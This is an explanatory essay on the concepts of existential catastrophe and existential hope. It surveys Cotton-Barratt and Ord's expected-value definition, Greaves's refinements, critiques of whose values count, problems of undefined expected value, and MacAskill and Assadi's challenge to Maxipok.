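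Good news raises the same problem as the comet. In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Sandberg gives as one ground for hope that we may discover facts that greatly expand the size and value of our future. An observer who already knew those facts would see no jump in expected value when we discovered them. The discovery would be a eucatastrophe only if it allowed people to do something valuable that they probably would not have done otherwise.

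### Hope as a cause

Cotton-Barratt and Ord believe that people are already pursuing both aims. Some try to reduce existential risk by identifying and averting specific threats. Others try to increase existential hope by steering humanity towards a world "robustly well-prepared to face whatever obstacles come".

Greaves finds the link between preparation and eucatastrophes unclear. If the obstacles are further dangers of existential catastrophe, preparing for them is just a general way of reducing existential risk. A simple example supports her view. If preparation cuts the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent, and survival is worth 100, expected value rises from 80 to 90. That gain is well worth having but far short of a doubling. To produce a eucatastrophe, preparation would have to save humanity from a much worse position or make much better futures possible.

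In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked whether effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, should work on existential hope as well as existential risk. They would identify something that would greatly increase the expected value of the future, then try to achieve it. He suggested government with a longer-term focus, and a change in values that made it normal to care about avoiding suffering. He added that longer-term government might be beneficial because it would lower existential risk once in place, which makes it hard to separate from ordinary risk reduction.

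Cotton-Barratt's better argument for the distinction is about how people look for strategies. A reader objected that the main way to influence the future is to make sure it lasts a long time. Cotton-Barratt tended to agree, but he worried that thinking about risks leads people to tackle each risk directly, when it might be better to aim for a good intermediate state of the world. Greaves's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because two projects can produce the same kind of benefit even if people who list threats would think of only one of them. But the argument is a claim about psychology, and Cotton-Barratt offered no evidence for it.

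Cotton-Barratt also compared existential hope with "trajectory change", a term from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis for a lasting change in the course of the future. He thought existential hope had the advantage that we can estimate expectations now, whereas it is extremely hard to tell when a trajectory has changed, because nobody knows how the long-term future would otherwise have gone.

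Readers of the post proposed other hopes, including drought-resistant crops, the computer emulation of whole brains and the automation of all necessary work. One reply pointed out that the last two might raise expected value enormously in the medium term, but that their long-term effect is unclear because we would expect someone to develop them eventually anyway. Expected value already takes into account an invention that is almost certain to come. Getting it early may still be very good, but only because of the extra years with it and any effect on what follows. Greaves leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people can do much about.

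### What happened to the phrase

The term "existential hope" was a compromise because English has no word for the chance of a good thing, Cotton-Barratt explained in the discussion of *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*. Earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", but someone warned that the word was obscure and that most people would notice the "catastrophe" inside it. One reader suggested "existential dream", which Cotton-Barratt found interesting, but he thought a dream, unlike a risk, doesn't sound like something that can increase or decrease. Another reader objected that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair. Cotton-Barratt hadn't noticed this, but did not think it was reason enough to drop the term.

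Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, created ExistentialHope.com, a website named after the 2015 report. Moore (2018) announced the site in August 2018. Its purpose was to get people to imagine good futures clearly and consider how to bring them about. The institute's later newsletter, *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, still quoted the expected-value definition of a eucatastrophe. In the same issue, the institute offered a reward for a better word, because many people heard "eucatastrophe" as an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe". It also invited stories about a dog revived after being frozen, as an example of an event that might inspire existential hope, but nobody tried to show that such a revival would double the expected value of the future.

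The Existential Hope project has since dropped expected value from its explanation of the phrase. Its newsletter *What if the future could actually be good?* defines existential hope as a "belief" that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes rather than merely survives. Existential hope was originally defined as a probability, which could be high even if everyone despaired. The project's $10,000 meme prize, with a deadline of 1 November 2026, asked for realistic, hopeful futures and suggested "humanity overcoming a big risk" as one possible theme. Under the 2015 definition, overcoming a risk would count as an existential eucatastrophe only if the risk had been big enough to make survival unlikely. The looser meaning has attracted funding. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026), a grant notice from July, lists $485,000 to expand the programme and create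 "compelling, actionable visions" to guide technology.

SJ Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) uses "existential hope" in yet another sense. In CSER's announcement of the talk *Finding existential hope*, it means the possibility that humanity is the first species on Earth able both to contemplate its own annihilation and to shape its future to avoid it. Hope in this sense is largely the ability to reduce existential risk, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord's contrast between averting threats and seeking gains mostly disappears. The publisher of Beard's *Existential Hope* (2025) presents the book as a response to "existential anxiety" and the struggle to find meaning, which is close to the association the reader had warned about ten years earlier.

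Work closer to the original idea now goes by another name. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) looks for ways to make the future truly great, given that humanity survives. In Greaves's model, this means making the future worth 100 more likely and survival worth only 10 less likely.

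## What does the definition leave in dispute?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition leaves open how much a future is worth, because "value" in it means whatever we care about. One person may judge a future to be worth 100 and another only 10. People can therefore agree on every fact and probability and still disagree about which events are existential catastrophes.

### Whose values?

People can apply the definition to the same event and disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because they value the outcome differently. Suppose humanity permanently loses the ability to develop new technology but lives sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years. Two people put the expected value of the future at 80 beforehand. One thinks that most of what matters lies in settling the galaxy and values the billion years on Earth at 1, so this person sees a loss of 99 per cent and calls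 it an existential catastrophe. The other cares mainly about peace and equality and values those years at 70, which makes the event a setback that removes about 12 per cent of the expected value.

In the online discussion of the 2015 report, one commenter objected that the two older definitions don't rely on a particular moral theory, whereas the new one seems to need utilitarianism or something close to it. Cotton-Barratt replied that Bostrom's definition already depended on values in the same way, through the word "desirable". He thought it appropriate for what counts as an existential risk to vary with a person's moral framework, and denied that the new definition assumes any particular one. He conceded that the extinction definition avoids the issue and that this is an advantage.

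People can use the definition without valuing happiness or caring only about consequences, but their values must fit on a numerical scale. Otherwise, nobody could average them or take a fraction of the result. Someone who thinks that freedom and welfare can't be measured against each other will often be unable to apply the definition.

Another commenter complained that "value" is so vague that irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe for Christians. The earlier answer about the comet covers part of this, because if there was never going to be an afterlife, the proof doesn't take one away, and an observer who already knew the facts would see no fall in expected value. The proof could be a catastrophe only for people who value the faith itself, and a definition based on their values ought to count it as one.

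Cremer and Kemp raised a more political objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that dominates research on existential risk and combines total utilitarianism (ranking outcomes by total well-being), transhumanism (looking forward to technologically enhanced successors to humans), and strong longtermism (giving priority to effects on the far future in at least some decisions). They argue that few people hold all three views, and they treat the expected-value definition as a reworking of the same approach. In a revised version of the paper (2024), they write that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system".

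Some critics accept that the 2015 definition is neutral in theory, but object that researchers interpret "value" in terms of techno-utopian goals and that the abstract wording hides this. Bostrom refers explicitly to technological maturity, so critics can at least see what they are rejecting. Their main evidence is the last chapter of Ord's *The Precipice*, which dwells on expansion into space. That chapter is evidence about the book rather than the 2015 report, which never mentions space settlement or enhanced humans and uses a tyranny and the origin of life as its main examples.

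Still, someone has to decide what counts as valuable before anyone can use the definition, and so far a small group of researchers, mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, has made most of those decisions. The charge is therefore stronger against the field than against the definition. "Invariably" is also an overstatement, because researchers could apply several value systems and report which events qualify under all of them. Cremer and Kemp themselves ask the field to separate risks that look threatening under a broad range of values from those that depend on one idea of humanity's potential.

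Their main remedy is to separate the ethics from the study of risk. Scientists would estimate the chances of extinction and of global catastrophes, while philosophers and the public debated how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. This would prevent some confusion, since journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. But permanent tyranny doesn't fit neatly into either half, because political scientists can study how likely a regime is to last but need values to say which lasting regimes are disasters.

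Cotton-Barratt and Ord have since moved some way towards the critics, both suggesting in correspondence with Greaves that a purely descriptive definition, one without evaluative words, might have advantages. Scientists in some settings avoid evaluative language and might discuss existential risk more readily without it. With a descriptive definition, people whose values conflict could agree on which events are existential catastrophes and argue about how bad those events are, whereas with an evaluative definition they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue about which events qualify.

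Greaves doesn't think either kind of argument is clearly more useful. She answers the worry about scientists by keeping the concept evaluative and using it to choose specific events, such as lock-in through artificial intelligence, for scientists to study in plainer terms. In practice this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want.

Nobody has yet found a descriptive definition that covers more than extinction. A commenter on the 2015 report mentioned an attempt to define existential risk as a reduction in the number of options open to us. The commenter expected that counting options would turn into a physics problem, such as counting particles and the ways of arranging them, which isn't what anyone cares about. Greaves points out that anyone who replaces "value" with a description of the important cases relies on their own beliefs about which cases are important. Their values then influence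 which description they choose, but the definition doesn't state them.

### Lost value or lost expected value?

Greaves considers an alternative that counts the value an event actually destroys. Under that alternative, people in Example B would be unsure whether a catastrophe had happened. She also worries that this definition covers too much.

Suppose you help someone across the road. The small delay changes which children are later born, and a century later, a chain of such effects leads to a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the person destroyed most of the value of the future, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", but possibly right. Classifying the help this way wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping people across roads, because refusing could just as easily have led to a dictatorship.

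We could try to exclude the case by counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths were in the Boxing Day tsunami. But this rule would also exclude the standard examples, because most of the harm done by early extinction or a lasting dictatorship is spread over the ages that follow. We could instead count only harm that was reasonably predictable. Greaves replies that a predictable loss of value is very nearly a loss of expected value, so it is more natural to use expected value from the start. Helping someone across the road then counts as harmless, since as far as anyone can tell it makes a dictatorship no more likely.

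The actual-loss definition would still suit a historian looking back better than someone deciding what to prevent, who has only expectations to go on.

### Must the loss be permanent?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord left out Bostrom's word "permanent". Greaves puts it back because of an invented case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In it, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, who all live in unrelieved torment. They outnumber everyone we would expect to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

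Suppose the future is worth 80 without the sadist, and the suffering the sadist causes is worth −80. Expected value then falls to 0, as it would if humanity went extinct. The 2015 definition therefore counts the sadist's act as an existential catastrophe, even though people in 2200 have prospects as good as ever.

Greaves suggests that we might want to exclude cases of vast but temporary suffering, though not because they are less bad. The dangers that worry researchers in reality would make the whole future worse, and adding "permanent" to the definition directs attention to them, but it also makes the definition narrower and more complicated. Anyone who thinks that preventing suffering on this scale would be as urgent as preventing extinction has a good reason to leave "permanent" out.

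The word "permanent" is also ambiguous. The sadist's damage is permanent in one sense, because the value of the future counted from the 2020s onwards will always be lower than it would have been. To exclude the case, we have to restart the count at each later date and ask whether the future from then on has lost a large fraction of its expected value, which it hasn't after 2200.

This would bring back the trouble with Example B if we updated the probabilities after an escape, because the loss would then turn out to have been temporary. If we keep the probabilities from around the time of the takeover, every later period has lost about 99 per cent of its expected value, and the takeover qualifies whether or not anyone escapes. Greaves can choose this option because she already ties her probabilities to a time.

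On her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it makes humanity permanently lose a large fraction of its expected value. She measures the fraction against immediate, painless extinction, uses evidential probabilities, and uses counterfactual imaging to work out what the event brings about.

### Does the future have an expected value?

Sandberg warns that expected value might be undefined. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the expected value of our own future may well be. He assumes that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, and that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in every life. He doesn't assume that any outcome is infinitely good.

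A standard puzzle called the Pasadena game shows how finite outcomes can cause the problem. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss number n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value should be

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum approaches 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, the sum becomes 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, which approaches 1.04. Other orders can give any total. Nothing in the game determines which order to use, so it has no expected value.

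Wilkinson then models what happens after our specific predictions about the future run out, perhaps in a thousand years or a billion. He imagines life spread over many settlements, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries so far apart that no disaster can travel between them. Each settlement may die out or found another, and founding another is at least as likely. Life in them may be good or bad on average. In this model, the probability of an enormous total shrinks only slowly as the total grows. He approximates it with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a future with value v is

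p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

where a and b are positive constants. To find the average, we multiply each value by its probability density and add up the results. For good futures up to some large value L, the sum is roughly 2a√L. Making L four times larger doubles it, so it grows without limit. The bad futures give an equally unlimited negative sum, and infinity minus infinity has no definite answer.

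If there is any chance, however small, that the future resembles the Aquila game, the overall expected value of the future is undefined too, and "a large fraction" of it has no meaning. Even human extinction would then not count as an existential catastrophe, because the expected value would be 0 afterwards but undefined before.

One could resist the argument by appealing to physics. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that current theories seem to allow only finitely many arrangements of matter and energy in the accessible universe. If that limits value, the expected value exists. Wilkinson replies that we probably don't know that growth must stop, since civilisations might, for example, be able to create new universes. He does accept that we might *know* that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, and could then give it a probability of zero. A critic could say the same about limitless growth,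 though the success of that reply would depend largely on whether our physics is secure enough to count as knowledge.

Replacing expected value with another measure of uncertain prospects, as Greaves allows, helps only partly. One option is to let extra value count for less as the total grows, and extra badness count for less as things get worse. Taking the cube root of value, for instance, gives the Aquila game a finite average. But the fraction lost then depends on the curve used. A disaster that cuts every possible future to an eighth of its value reduces expected value by 87.5 per cent, but the expected cube root of value by only 50 per cent. With a threshold of 60 per cent, it would be an existential catastrophe on the first measure but not the second.

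Wilkinson prefers to keep expected value wherever it gives an answer and extend it to the difficult cases. His method ignores equally small slices of probability at the best and worst ends, averages the rest, and takes the limit as the slices shrink to zero. If good and bad futures balance exactly, the average is 0 and extinction is no loss. If good futures are more likely, even a slight increase in the chance of reaching them outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. This ranks the options, but when the gap between survival and extinction is unlimited, we still can't take a meaningful fraction of it.

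We could compare the averages before the slices disappear, but the result would then depend on how we trim. Suppose good futures are more likely, and a disaster halves humanity's chance of reaching the Aquila game, with a value of 0 if humanity doesn't reach it. The loss approaches 75 per cent if we trim equal slices of probability, but 50 per cent if we trim every outcome beyond some huge value, as a rival theory by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran does.

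The actual-loss definition avoids this problem, since every future that might happen has a finite value. But people can't use it to decide in advance which events to treat as catastrophes.

### Is a threshold useful?

Even if expected value exists, a threshold is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. Bostrom said they are, but in *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that they probably aren't. They are challenging "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They use Bostrom's definition, but their argument affects any definition with a high threshold.

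They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The letter x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which we waste our time or money. Counting from a guaranteed catastrophe as 0, the change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is the trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving civilisation better or worse.

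In the world-government case described earlier, with a surviving civilisation worth 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Together they lower expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Under maxipok, only the gain of 0.01 matters, but the government would be worth having only if it reduced the value of the surviving civilisation by less than 1 per cent.

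Such cases would rarely matter if nearly all futures were close to worthless or close to some very high value, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is best and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. A second argument is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. They answer that badness seems to have no matching limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. A third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other. They are undecided about whether it is, but point out that several groups could divide up space. If the groups that used their share in the best way held 30 per cent of space, the future would have roughly 30 per cent of its possible value.

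In reply to the forum post *Against Maxipok*, which summarises the paper, one commenter thought that dividing space among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because their differences would average out and most surviving civilisations would have similar totals. Another argued that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow something else. The same commenter found a weaker claim plausible: most lock-ins that take us away from the best futures leave less than 10 per cent of the value. If so, the losses would meet even the stricter of Greaves's thresholds, and a focus on existential catastrophes would miss few of the important lock-ins. Another reply was that governments with opposing values could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to lock in.

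MacAskill and Assadi want people concerned with the long term to work on "grand challenges", not just existential risk. A grand challenge is an event where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. The world-government decision changes it by about 4 per cent, which is well above that threshold but far below the 50 per cent that Greaves gives as a possible meaning of "a large fraction".

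However, the 2015 definition is based on how much an event would destroy, while the grand-challenge threshold is based on how much difference people's decisions could make. A cosmic disaster that nobody could prevent would be an existential catastrophe but not a grand challenge. Removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is a grand challenge because it raises expected value by about 1 per cent, although the extinction itself would destroy everything.

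The lower threshold is therefore better for choosing what to work on. It also partly addresses Cremer and Kemp's complaint that existing definitions don't specify how severe a loss must be and so can't support repeatable risk assessments. But applying it would require distinguishing a change of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent, which is much harder than recognising that most of the future has been lost.
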